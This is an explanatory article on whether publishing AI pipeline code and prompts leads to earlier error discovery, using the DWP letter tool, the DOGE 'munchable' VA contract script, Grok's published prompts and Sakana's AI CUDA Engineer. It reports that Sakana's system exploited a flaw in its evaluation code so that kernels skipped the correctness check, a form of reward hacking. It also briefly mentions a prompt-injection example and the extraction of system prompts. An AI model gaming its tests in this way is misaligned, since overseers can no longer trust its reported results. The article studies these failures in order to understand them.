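# Does public access to AI deployment code and prompts lead to earlier error discovery?

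## What counts as finding an error earlier, and what can be published?

Public access to AI deployment code and prompts means that a government or company publishes the working parts of an AI system it uses, and anyone may read them without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. Vetted access is narrower, allowing only named outsiders to inspect the material under conditions such as a court order. People who want more openness borrow an argument from open-source software, whose code anyone may read. They argue that outsiders catch mistakes that the makers miss, and catch them sooner. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (Ross Anderson, 2005) credits the programmer Eric Raymond with the slogan for this belief, "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". An AI system has more to inspect than code, and some of its mistakes do not appear in any file.

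### The parts of a pipeline

One example comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and receives a lot of post that is not on its own forms. According to *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a description DWP published in November 2025, a tool reads about 25,000 of these documents a day but does not decide claims. Software turns each scan into text and removes personal details. A language model, BART, then looks for signs that the writer may be in trouble, such as financial hardship or thoughts of suicide, and staff review a daily list of the people it flags. Letters that are not flagged get one of nine labels, such as "change of address", so that they reach the right team.

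Now suppose that another benefits office builds the same sort of tool around a newer, chatbot-style model. Its AI pipeline, meaning everything that turns an input into a result in use, would include:

- the program code that splits letters into pages and routes them
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before it sees a letter
- the exact version of the model
- settings, such as how high a score must be before a letter counts as urgent
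- the data, from the letters themselves to the examples used in testing
- the steps at which a person checks the result.

The office could publish most of that. It could not publish the letters, which contain people's private information, and if it rents the model from a company, it has no weights (the learned numbers inside the model) to publish. A US executive order (Federal Register, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It directs the federal budget office to let AI vendors meet a rule on ideological transparency by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid requiring weights where practicable.

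Owners publish less than they could. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool that groups the public's responses to government consultations into themes, and it published the code. DSIT's *Consult* (May 2025) also describes the pipeline: templates that hold the instructions, batching when there are too many answers for one prompt, retries when the model's host rejects a request, and checks that the output has the right structure. But under "model version" it gives only the version of the interface that software uses to call the model, so an outsider can't tell which release of GPT-4o produced the results. DWP entered "N/A" in the same field, linked to no code, and mentioned label synonyms and confidence thresholds without giving their values. DWP has withheld more about other welfare algorithms. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights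 at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that officials treated even the coding languages as too sensitive to release.

Companies also differ in what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude chatbots, reportedly without the descriptions of the tools the model can use, and xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok. A published prompt may still differ from the one in use. After Grok produced antisemitic output in July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt. That passage appeared nowhere in the published history, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, so nobody could have found it by reading that history.

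### Five kinds of error

A defect is any fault that makes a system do something other than what it should. The hypothetical letter sorter could have at least five kinds of defect, and each shows up in different material.

| Kind of defect | Example in the letter sorter | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | The program drops every page after the tenth | The code |
| Wrong or vague instruction | The prompt asks for "vulnerable" writers and never defines the word | The system prompt, read beside the office's own policy |
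| Data error | A table sends housing letters to a team that closed last year | The data, or a good description of it |
| Model error | The model takes a suicidal remark for a complaint about a late payment | Outputs that a person has checked |
| Vulnerability (a defect an attacker can use to gain access or cause harm) | A sentence in a letter orders the model to mark it urgent, and the model obeys | Code and prompt together, or a deliberate attack |

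Prompts need a separate category from code because no compiler rejects a badly written sentence. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways prompts fail. Anyone who can read could spot many of these defects, such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions and missing criteria. A welfare adviser who has never programmed might notice these faster than an engineer would. Other defects are not visible in the prompt's text. If a letter is very long, for example, the model may lose an earlier instruction without any warning.

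Reading the open code also cannot show how often a model gets things wrong. To measure that for Consult, DSIT had a senior policy adviser decide the correct themes for a sample of responses, then compared the AI and two other advisers with that standard. The AI matched it 62% of the time and the two advisers 70–73%. A response can have several themes and the score gave no credit for partial matches, so these figures understate performance. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, which leaves some doubt about what counts as an error in this kind of work.

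A plain account of the testing can still help outsiders spot possible gaps without seeing the code. Before launch, DWP tried its letter tool on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Once the tool was in live use, staff checked its outputs by hand every day. From this account, an outsider can question whether two real letters were enough.

Some defects arise only from the interaction between a model and the code around it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines such bugs in AI agents, in which a model carries out a task step by step while ordinary code, called the harness, runs its commands and manages its memory. The researchers read 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four open-source projects and found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model gave a particular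 response that the harness could not handle properly. In one, the harness summarized a long session but left out which files the agent had already edited, so the agent made a new plan as though it had just started. In 108 of the 255 cases, the result looked plausible and no warning appeared, so users had to compare the agent's account of its work with the logs or the changed files to detect the failure. The code for all four projects was already public. For bugs like these, public code probably helps people explain a failure more than it helps them discover it.

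### From publication to correction

Time to discovery is the time from when a defect enters a system in use to when someone able to report it recognizes it. An effective reader is a person or AI system that examines the material with enough skill and effort to notice the defect. Since discovery alone doesn't repair a defect, an effective reader has to look at the right part, see the fault and tell the owner, who then has to believe the report and change something.

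Systems for reporting AI flaws work poorly. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 of them and talked to the people who use them. Many researchers who find flaws did not know that channels such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's existed, or which one applied. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. Developers need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms have a separate field only for the model's name and leave the rest to free text. In the two British examples, DSIT gives an email address for Consult, but DWP entered "N/A" under contact email, so a charity worker who noticed a fault in the letter tool would first have to find out whom to tell.

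Owners often leave reported faults unfixed. Of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 62 ended with a fix in the code, 38 drew no response from a developer, and 39 were attributed by developers to the model. Most of the remaining discussions ended without a decision on where to make the fix. Users had written fixes for 114 of the bugs, and the projects adopted 43. These figures may well overstate how often projects act on reports, since the study kept only reports that had already attracted comments or a proposed fix. A benefits office that rents its model would be in a harder position than these projects, because its staff could not retrain a faulty model. The problem is older than AI. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them.

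### Earlier than what?

"Earlier" can mean before the system goes into use, before it harms anyone, or before insiders would have noticed the error. A discovery may be early in one sense and late in another.

The discovery of an error is easiest to date when it happens before the system is in use. DSIT published its description of Consult while the tool was still in development and its code was already open, so outsiders could inspect it before departments relied on it. The UK government has since reported that the pilot supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments. Time to discovery is zero for any defect found before use, because it is measured from when the system enters use. The relevant comparison is therefore how many defects remain at launch in tools that outsiders could inspect beforehand and in similar tools that they could not.

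To judge whether an error was found before it caused harm, compare the date of discovery with the date someone was first harmed. If the letter sorter drops the eleventh page of every letter, the first harm may take months to occur, because few people write letters that long. If it misreads suicidal remarks, even finding the error on the first day could be too late. Often only the owner's records show when the first harm occurred, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether they found the error in time.

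It is hardest to establish that an outsider found a defect earlier than the staff would have. Once the outsider reports it and the office fixes it, nobody can observe when the staff would have found it. A convincing test would take many similar tools, publish a random half of them, and track the same kinds of defect in both halves.

### How much two readers could change

A small model explains that last comparison. Anderson uses a standard result from the study of software reliability. If testers find a given bug at a steady rate of r per month, the chance that it stays hidden falls exponentially with time. After t months that chance is e^(−rt), and the average time to discovery is 1/r months.

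The numbers in this example are invented. The office's staff find a vague instruction in the prompt at a rate of 0.05 a month, so the average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 months. The office then publishes the prompt, and 200 people visit the page. Of these, 198 skim it and leave. The other two are effective readers, who each find the defect at the same rate as the staff. The combined rate is 0.15 a month, so the average wait falls to 6.7 months and the chance that the defect lasts a full year drops from 55% to 17%. If every visitor had skimmed, the wait would still be 20 months, whether there were 200 visitors or 200,000.

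The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the two readers lose interest after three months, the average wait rises back to about 15 months. If publication leads the staff to relax because they assume the public is checking, and their rate falls to 0.02, the wait with no effective readers becomes 50 months, longer than before publication. Adding the rates also assumes that the readers search independently, but two people with the same training who read the same page will tend to flag the same sentences. Readers have a rate of zero for defects that the published material does not show, such as the model's misreading of a suicidal remark.

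Outsiders can also find defects without the code, by using the system and observing its behavior. Anderson cites an estimate that bugs in mature software are three to five times harder to find this way. But a popular commercial program may have tens of thousands of such testers, who together soon find more than a few people with the code would. The letter sorter has no outside testers. In DWP's real version, neither the public nor the staff interact with the tool directly, so a claimant can't try a second letter and compare the results. Publication might therefore matter more for a back-office tool than for a chatbot, provided that someone reads what the office publishes. However, whatever speeds up defenders also speeds up attackers, which is the subject of Anderson's own theorem.

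### Why cause is hard to show

Real open and closed systems are hard to compare because they also differ in other ways. Anderson suggests that programmers may take more care when they know that others will read their work, that open projects may attract more skilled people, and that their users may find it easier to report a problem. Any of these could give an open system a cleaner record, even if no outsider read its code. The extra care would still be a benefit of publication. An official who rewrites a muddled prompt because it is about to be published has found an error earlier, even though no outsider pointed it out.

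Data on how long errors last leave out the errors nobody has found. *How long do vulnerabilities live in the code* (2022) measures only the lifetimes of vulnerabilities that were eventually fixed, so a short average may only mean that people have found the easy bugs. The average age at repair has also been rising, partly because the code itself is getting older, so a longer average doesn't necessarily mean that people have become worse at searching.

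Counting reports does not solve this. If the office opens its letter sorter and receives ten defect reports within a month, while a closed tool in the next department receives none, the open tool may be worse, or people may have looked at it harder. Andrew Meneely and Brandon Keller make the general point in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). They write that a mouse in a trap proves that the house had a mouse and that the trap works, while an empty trap proves very little. Nobody knows the true number of vulnerabilities in a program, so a count of repairs cannot separate the effort spent searching from the quality of the program. Ruohonen replied in *Vulnerability Counts* (2025) that the argument was not new and that he had made it himself.

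Anderson's comparison of Windows with Linux shows how much interpretation a vulnerability count needs. Around 2005, each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, in principle, far more people encountering its bugs. He inferred that better code or better testing must have made up the difference for Linux, but the equal totals don't show which. Finding out would require a record of when each defect entered the system, who noticed it, and whether that person was reading the source or had seen the program fail.

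## What did outsiders find when AI prompts and scripts were published?

Three episodes from 2025 show some of what outsiders found when AI prompts and scripts were published. In the first, an engineer posted the script he had used to mark US government contracts for cancellation. In the second, Elon Musk's company xAI published the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, and kept updating them through a series of scandals. In the third, the Japanese company Sakana AI released thousands of small programs that its AI system had written, along with claims about how fast they ran. Any of the three could sound like a success for openness if the order of events were left vague, so the dates come first.

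| System | In use | Material made public | Outsiders recognized the fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs contract script | From March 18, 2025 | Late March | Journalists, probably by early May; story on June 6 | Staff reportedly fixed some contract values, date unknown |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 7–8, for 16 hours | Prompts from May, without the lines xAI later blamed | Users, within hours, from the posts | xAI paused the bot on July 8 and later removed the code |
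| Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions | From July 9 | Prompts from May | Users, within about two days, from the searches on screen | xAI changed the prompt by July 15 |
| Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | Announced February 20 | Same day | Programmers, within about a day | Sakana withdrew its claims within days |

### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, had 76,000 contracts by its own count. According to ProPublica (2025), Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur with no background in health care or government, arrived on March 17 to help. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Musk then led. By the next day he had finished the first version of a script,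 using AI to write some of the code. The script sorted contracts into those to keep and those he called "munchable".

The script ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, sending only the first 10,000 characters each time. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it would be closer to 1,700. On the first pass the model extracted ten details, such as the vendor's name and the total value, and on the second it applied a set of rules. Direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, was Level 0 and safe. Consultants whose work VA staff could not take over were Level 1, also safe. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, and so was any service that VA employees could easily provide themselves. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts, more than 2,000 of them, at the top.

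Many of the faults are visible in the prompt itself, which ProPublica published with comments from experts in AI and procurement. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the wording. Lavingia never defined "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultants" or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), although each could determine whether a contract was canceled. He told the model to distinguish medical support from psychosocial support but didn't say which to keep. He also asked it to consider whether maintenance prices looked reasonable, without giving it any prices to compare. His system prompt, which was full of rules about what to cancel, preceded both passes, even though the model only had to copy out facts in the first.

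The rules protect "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but list "healthcare technology management" as munchable, even though hospitals use the second phrase for the department that maintains their medical equipment. ProPublica's published commentary doesn't mention this contradiction, and its experts came from AI, public policy and procurement. Seeing the contradiction takes some knowledge of hospitals, so a hospital technician with no interest in AI might have caught it on a first reading.

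Other faults appeared only in the results. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the results by value would have seen the repeated figure and known that something was wrong, even without opening a contract. Someone reading the prompt would have had no reason to expect that number, and could tell from the code only that the method was risky, because the script used a language model to find values that the government already publishes in databases such as USASpending. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, called it the "lazy approach".

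The main faults called for quite different materials:

| What was wrong or in doubt | What a reader needed to see it |
|---|---|
| The model saw only the start of each contract | The code |
| Key terms had no definition | The prompt |
| The model supplied values that public databases already held | The code, and some knowledge of federal records |
| About 1,100 contracts had the same value | The results |
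| Audit contracts came out as munchable despite a written exception for audits | The prompt and the results |
| The script marked the upkeep of patient lifts as munchable | The results and the contract itself |
| Whether the short excerpt was avoidable | An interview |
| Which flagged contracts VA went on to cancel | Procurement records, and people who knew the contracts |

The contract for patient lifts shows how much a rule's application can differ from the rule itself. Staff use these ceiling-mounted devices to reposition patients, and the contract described them as critical safety equipment. The model filled in "not found" for every detail of the contract, then classified it as meeting the criteria for cancellation, citing a lack of evidence linking it to clinical care. A careful reader of the prompt might have asked what the model would do when it had no information, but could have learned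 the answer only from the results.

A comment in the code explained that the excerpt was cut off to keep the text "within token limits", meaning the amount of text a model can take in at once. This baffled ProPublica's experts, because OpenAI's models could by then accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told the reporters that VA's existing contract gave him only an older model. He also explained a list in the prompt headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors", which starts at number 2. He thought that someone at DOGE had looked at earlier results and complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough, and that he had rejected one of the suggestions.

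That list is also evidence about insiders, who had reviewed the results and corrected what they took to be errors. All three surviving corrections made the script mark more contracts for cancellation, and none protected a contract it had wrongly flagged. Insiders under pressure to find savings looked for missed cancellations, while the journalists and their experts looked for wrongful ones. Publication can therefore lead outsiders to look for errors that even hard-working staff are not looking for.

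### Ten weeks on GitHub

Lavingia published a version of the script on GitHub in late March. Alexandra Ulmer of Reuters reports that he had asked Musk for permission at a staff meeting that month. Lavingia told ProPublica that he wanted others to use and improve the script, and his project page asked for feedback. The code had been public for about ten weeks when ProPublica published its stories on June 6.

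ProPublica found the faults through leaked code, not through GitHub. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) traces the investigation to a source who sent the reporter Vernal Coleman internal documents, including a memo about automating the choice of contracts. The source later supplied the code on an SD card, with some early results and the contracts that the script had flagged. GIJN doesn't date the handover, but it says the reporters approached Lavingia after they had the code, and one of them spoke to him off the record while he still worked at DOGE. He lost his computer access in early May, so ProPublica probably received the code between March 18 and early May. That could be before or after Lavingia posted it.

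Lavingia said that a couple of VA contractors messaged him when they saw the public copy, because they wanted to protect their contracts or learn why they had lost them. They had a strong motive to read closely and knew what their own contracts were for, so they could have been good at finding errors. Neither ProPublica nor GIJN mentions any of them reporting one. A contractor would also have little reason to check the other 2,000 contracts after working out why the model flagged theirs.

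A reader found a second script after the story was published. In a thread from that day on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied by the site frontpage, one commenter linked to Lavingia's GitHub page. Another looked through it and found a script that neither of ProPublica's June 6 stories describes. This script had a model check internal VA memos for conflicts with Trump's executive orders, on subjects such as gender identity and climate policy. Like the first script, it cut each document off at 10,000 characters. The public code therefore led to a new finding, after journalists had given people a reason to open it. Most of the thread's roughly 100 comments are about politics, DOGE's recruits or Lavingia's character.

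The damage done by then is harder to determine. The script could not have chosen the largest group of cancellations. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King date the announcement of those 585 cancellations to March 3, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, in a letter to VA's acting inspector general published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) describes them as the result of reviewing nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. The total later fell to 447, according to *VA's DOGE cuts sting and will reduce efficiency*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). GIJN's article mentions about 600 cancellations just before it introduces the script, which makes the script sound more consequential than the dates allow.

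The senators' staff counted more than 650 terminated contracts between January 20 and May 30. By June 6, ProPublica had matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to DOGE's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The true number could be higher, because VA had refused to give Congress a complete and accurate list. The matches don't prove that the script caused the cancellations, since VA says its staff reviewed each decision several times. There is no public count of how many flagged contracts VA had cancelled when Lavingia posted his code, or when ProPublica received its copy.

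It is also unclear how much those reviews could catch. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract. Lavingia said that staff later corrected the wrong contract values. If so, insiders found the most striking error, perhaps before any journalist did. According to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025), he also wrote that he never got approval to put anything into production "that would actually improve American lives". The script still counts as a system in use, because VA employees received its list.

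As far as anyone has documented, publishing the script did not lead to earlier discovery of its faults. A hospital manager who read the prompt in its first week on GitHub and complained about the undefined terms would have exposed those faults about ten weeks before ProPublica's story. Earlier discovery would not necessarily have led to correction, though. Lavingia had invited feedback, but DOGE removed him after he spoke to *Fast Company* about his work, so from early May he could no longer change anything at VA. After the stories, ProPublica reported the senators' request for an investigation, but VA had already defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

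### Grok's published prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts because of a failure that everyone could already see. In May 2025 the chatbot, which replies to people on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report by the technology site The Verge, says that xAI promised to put its prompts on GitHub from then on.

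An incident from that February is a better example of an error that readers can find in a prompt. Users got Grok to display an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. People could see what was wrong by reading the instruction, without any test results. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking, and the company removed it. xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, but the public already had access in practice because Grok would show them to users who asked.

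In July, people reading Grok's published prompt came close to catching an error early. On July 7 The Verge reported that the prompt had a new instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could back them up. At about 11 that night, Pacific time, xAI updated some code. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, until the company shut it off on the afternoon of July 8. xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. At that point, readers seemed to have found the cause a day early.

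xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that the update had changed a "code path" upstream of the bot, meaning code that runs earlier and affects what the model receives. The update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Dataconomy's *xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic and violent posts* (2025) says that these included telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A bot that copies the tone of a hateful post will tend to write another one. Another of the old instructions, about not being afraid to offend people, was the passage missing from the published history.

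The readers who objected to the "politically incorrect" line had therefore spotted a real danger, though perhaps not the line that caused the failure. The public line and the hidden one are close in meaning, and both could have pushed the model the same way. Outsiders could not test xAI's account because the upstream code was private. The company also had an interest in clearing its model. According to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, also from The Verge, it said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between political extremes with the system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the large trained model on which Grok runs. He may have been describing a general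 problem rather than this incident. If the foundation model did contribute, though, readers might not have found the whole fault by studying the prompt.

Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because updating the public copy by hand was not working. Automatic publication would keep the public copy the same as the official prompt, but it would not reveal instructions that other code adds before the prompt reaches the model unless xAI published that code too.

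The next incident involved Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9. Within about two days, users who asked for its opinion on controversial subjects saw on screen that it was searching X for what Musk had said. When Willison asked about Israel and the Palestinians, the model looked up Musk's posts before answering. He then read the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. He guessed that because the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, it used Musk's views to form its answers. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed the prompt to discourage the behavior.

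The published prompt was useful here because it contained no instruction to agree with Musk. Without it, the obvious theory would have been that someone at xAI had given Grok that instruction, and a denial from the company would have convinced few people. The prompt made that theory much less likely but did not rule it out, since the events of the previous week had shown that instructions could reach Grok from elsewhere. The discovery came from the searches, which users could see because Grok 4 showed its steps. Showing those steps is a separate kind of disclosure from publishing a prompt.

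Keeping old prompts also lets outsiders test how changes affect a model's answers. In September 2025 the New York Times used Grok's published prompts to test how xAI's changes had affected the chatbot's politics. The reporters put 41 political questions, written by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok running under different prompts. They found that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Someone who had only read the prompts might have guessed the first result but probably not the second. The test came roughly two months after the changes, when people had already been arguing about the problem all summer. A newsroom or university could run the same test on the day a prompt changes if the company published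 the prompt and still offered the model.

xAI has kept the practice going. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing from 2026, shows the collection still public, with prompts for the main chatbot and for features such as search summaries. More than 4,100 people had bookmarked it, up from about 3,600 on xAI's own GitHub page the previous October. Nobody knows how many of them read each revision. Anthropic has posted the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with dates, so readers can compare one version with the next. For most other companies, outsiders rely on prompts that users have extracted from the chatbots. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, had what it presents as the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 2026. It also had prompts for Grok 4.2, although xAI publishes its own. Outsiders can't confirm that an extracted prompt is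 complete, and a model asked to recite its instructions may make some of them up. Some companies keep prompts secret partly as a defense against attackers.

### Finding the sentence that matters

A prompt's text also gives little idea of which instructions will have the most effect. Someone reading Lavingia's script in March 2025 would probably have focused on the instruction to cancel DEI contracts, since the administration was closing such programs across the government. But the script labeled very few contracts "munchable" for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages of a contract were unlikely to mention DEI.

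Two of the prompt's less striking lines had the most influence on the results. One was about being several layers removed from veterans' care, and the other was about services that employees could take over. Nearly every justification the model wrote contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third argued that VA could do the job in-house. More than 500 contracts matched a list of tasks that Lavingia considered easy to bring in-house, such as call centers, training and basic IT support. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought these were exactly the services that are cheaper to buy from outside. VA also had a hiring freeze, as Lavingia acknowledged, so it could not have recruited people to do the work. A reader could have made both objections from the prompt alone, but would not have known how many contracts they applied to.

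Written exceptions can be just as misleading. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", even though the prompt protected 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review, including checks on medical billing. In one case, the model flagged a contract after its output described the work as essential for accurate medical records and billing. A worried official who read the exceptions might have been reassured, because finding the error required comparing the instruction with the contracts the model flagged.

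The files xAI publishes for Grok are templates. A program inserts text or chooses between passages when the chatbot runs, so the finished prompt for a particular conversation may differ from the published file. Even with the finished prompt, readers could not be sure how the model would respond, as Musk's searches showed. A company could help readers more by also publishing a few dozen real inputs with private details removed, along with the full text the model received for each and the answers it gave. For the VA script, a few dozen rows of results might have been enough to expose the repeated $34 million figure, since it affected about 1,100 contracts.

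### Sakana's impossible speeds

On February 20, 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. Sakana reported speeds 10 to 100 times those of the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit. It published a paper, an archive of more than 17,000 kernels that outsiders could run, and a website for browsing them.

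Within about a day, programmers had tried some of the kernels and got very different timings. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, took one that Sakana listed as 150 times faster than the standard version. He pasted the code into OpenAI's o3-mini-high model and asked what was wrong with it, and the model identified a bug in 11 seconds. With the bug fixed, the kernel ran about three times slower than the standard version. Beyer thought the claim should have looked suspicious from the start, because such simple code had no chance of beating heavily optimized programs. Sakana's own benchmark results had also varied widely between runs.

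Sakana then published a correction in which it thanked the outside testers, naming the X user main_horse, and said its system had found a way to "cheat". The company's evaluation code was supposed to run each kernel and check its answer against a trusted one, but the system had found a flaw in how the code handled memory that let some kernels avoid the check. For example, a kernel can pass such a test without doing its work if the memory it returns still holds the trusted answer from the previous run. Skipping the work also makes the kernel look extremely fast. Sakana apologized and promised to revise the paper. Later in 2025, its researchers released robust-kbench, a new set of tests designed to be harder to exploit.

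Publication almost certainly brought this discovery forward. Sakana's researchers had looked at the results, believed them and announced them, so they were unlikely to find the mistake that same week on their own. The outsiders found it without waiting for a failure in use, and as far as is known, nobody had yet built a product on the kernels.

Conditions for finding errors were unusually good in Sakana's case, however. Its extraordinary claim had attracted experts, some of whom worked for competitors and would be glad to prove it wrong. Each of them could test a kernel in minutes on equipment they already had, and timing it gave a clear answer. Checking the VA script required a leak, a set of contracts, half a dozen experts and interviews with the script's author. Even then, whether VA needed a particular contract was partly a matter of judgment. Sakana was also making a research claim rather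 than running a service, so it could correct its mistake with an apology and a new version of the paper, whereas VA would have had to reinstate contracts.

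## How quickly are defects found in open-source software?

Outsiders found the fault in Sakana's kernels within about a day, but no documented report about the VA script appeared during its ten weeks on GitHub. Open-source software has a much longer record. Projects such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, keep a dated log of every change, so researchers can often work out when a programmer introduced a defect and when someone fixed it. Most of this research covers vulnerabilities, because public databases give each one a number.

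### What Raymond claimed

Eric Raymond wrote *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, to explain why Linux worked so well. Like most programmers, he had believed that a large program needed a few dedicated people to hunt for bugs for months before each release. But in the early 1990s Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day. His users tried it, reported what broke and often sent in fixes.

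Raymond used the name "Linus's Law" for the idea that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He put it informally as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Torvalds corrected an early version of it, saying that one person finds the problem, somebody else understands it, and "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted this but thought both steps tended to happen fast. People use a program in different ways and know different techniques, so each extra person might be the one for whom a particular bug is easy. They also have to coordinate only with the developer who collects the fixes, not with each other.

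This claim is narrower than the slogan suggests. Raymond's crowd is self-selected and runs the program as well as reading its code. Its members care enough to learn how the software works and try to fix it, so they are already effective readers. He doesn't say what happens if the code is public but few such people turn up. The law is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many people are "enough", so whenever a bug survives for years, a defender can say the crowd was too small.

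Raymond argued that Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false. But ordinary bugs annoy users, who complain, while a vulnerability can sit in a program for years because nothing visibly goes wrong until somebody attacks. In a 2015 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak link between having many bugs and having many vulnerabilities (abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list). Research on vulnerabilities therefore tests Raymond's claim where it is probably weakest. It may still be a fair guide to AI pipelines, which can also fail without visible signs, as when a claimant's eleventh page disappears and the claimant gets no error message.

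### Years in the code

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security their priority. They collected every vulnerability reported between May 1998 and November 2005, grouped closely related ones, and searched old versions of the source by hand to find when each began. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. At least 2.6 years passed before half of those 87 had been reported.

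That figure is a minimum because time was measured from the release of that first version, though some of the flaws were older, and because nobody knows how many were still undiscovered when the study ended. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of them after seven and a half years, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered. The decline may mean that fewer vulnerabilities remained, or only that fewer people were looking.

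In *How long do vulnerabilities live in the code*, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and four colleagues matched thousands of vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. They used each fix to estimate when the vulnerability was introduced, because finding this by hand would have taken far too long.

Their method relies on a command called "blame", which shows when somebody last changed a given line of code. Suppose that a fix made in 2017 replaces four lines. Three of them date from January 2012 and the fourth from January 2016. The method takes the average date, weighted by the number of lines:

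estimated start = (3 × 2012 + 1 × 2016) / 4 = 2013

The vulnerability would then have lasted about four years. When a fix adds lines without replacing any, the method uses the dates of the neighboring lines.

The researchers checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. The estimates were 117 days too long on average, and single estimates were often wrong by two years or more, so the method is useful only for averages over many cases. With 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error for the average is about six months either way.

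| Project | What it does | Vulnerabilities matched to a fix | Average lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 1,580 | 2.1 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 1,498 | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 1,473 | 4.7 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 132 | 5.2 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | 144 | 7.1 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 281 | 7.9 |
| tcpdump | Network monitoring | 115 | 8.7 |

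The vulnerabilities lasted an average of 4.1 years from the day the flawed code entered the project to the day of the last fix, so the time to discovery was somewhat shorter. The two browsers and the Linux kernel dominate that average, and counting each of the 11 projects equally raises it to 5.3 years.

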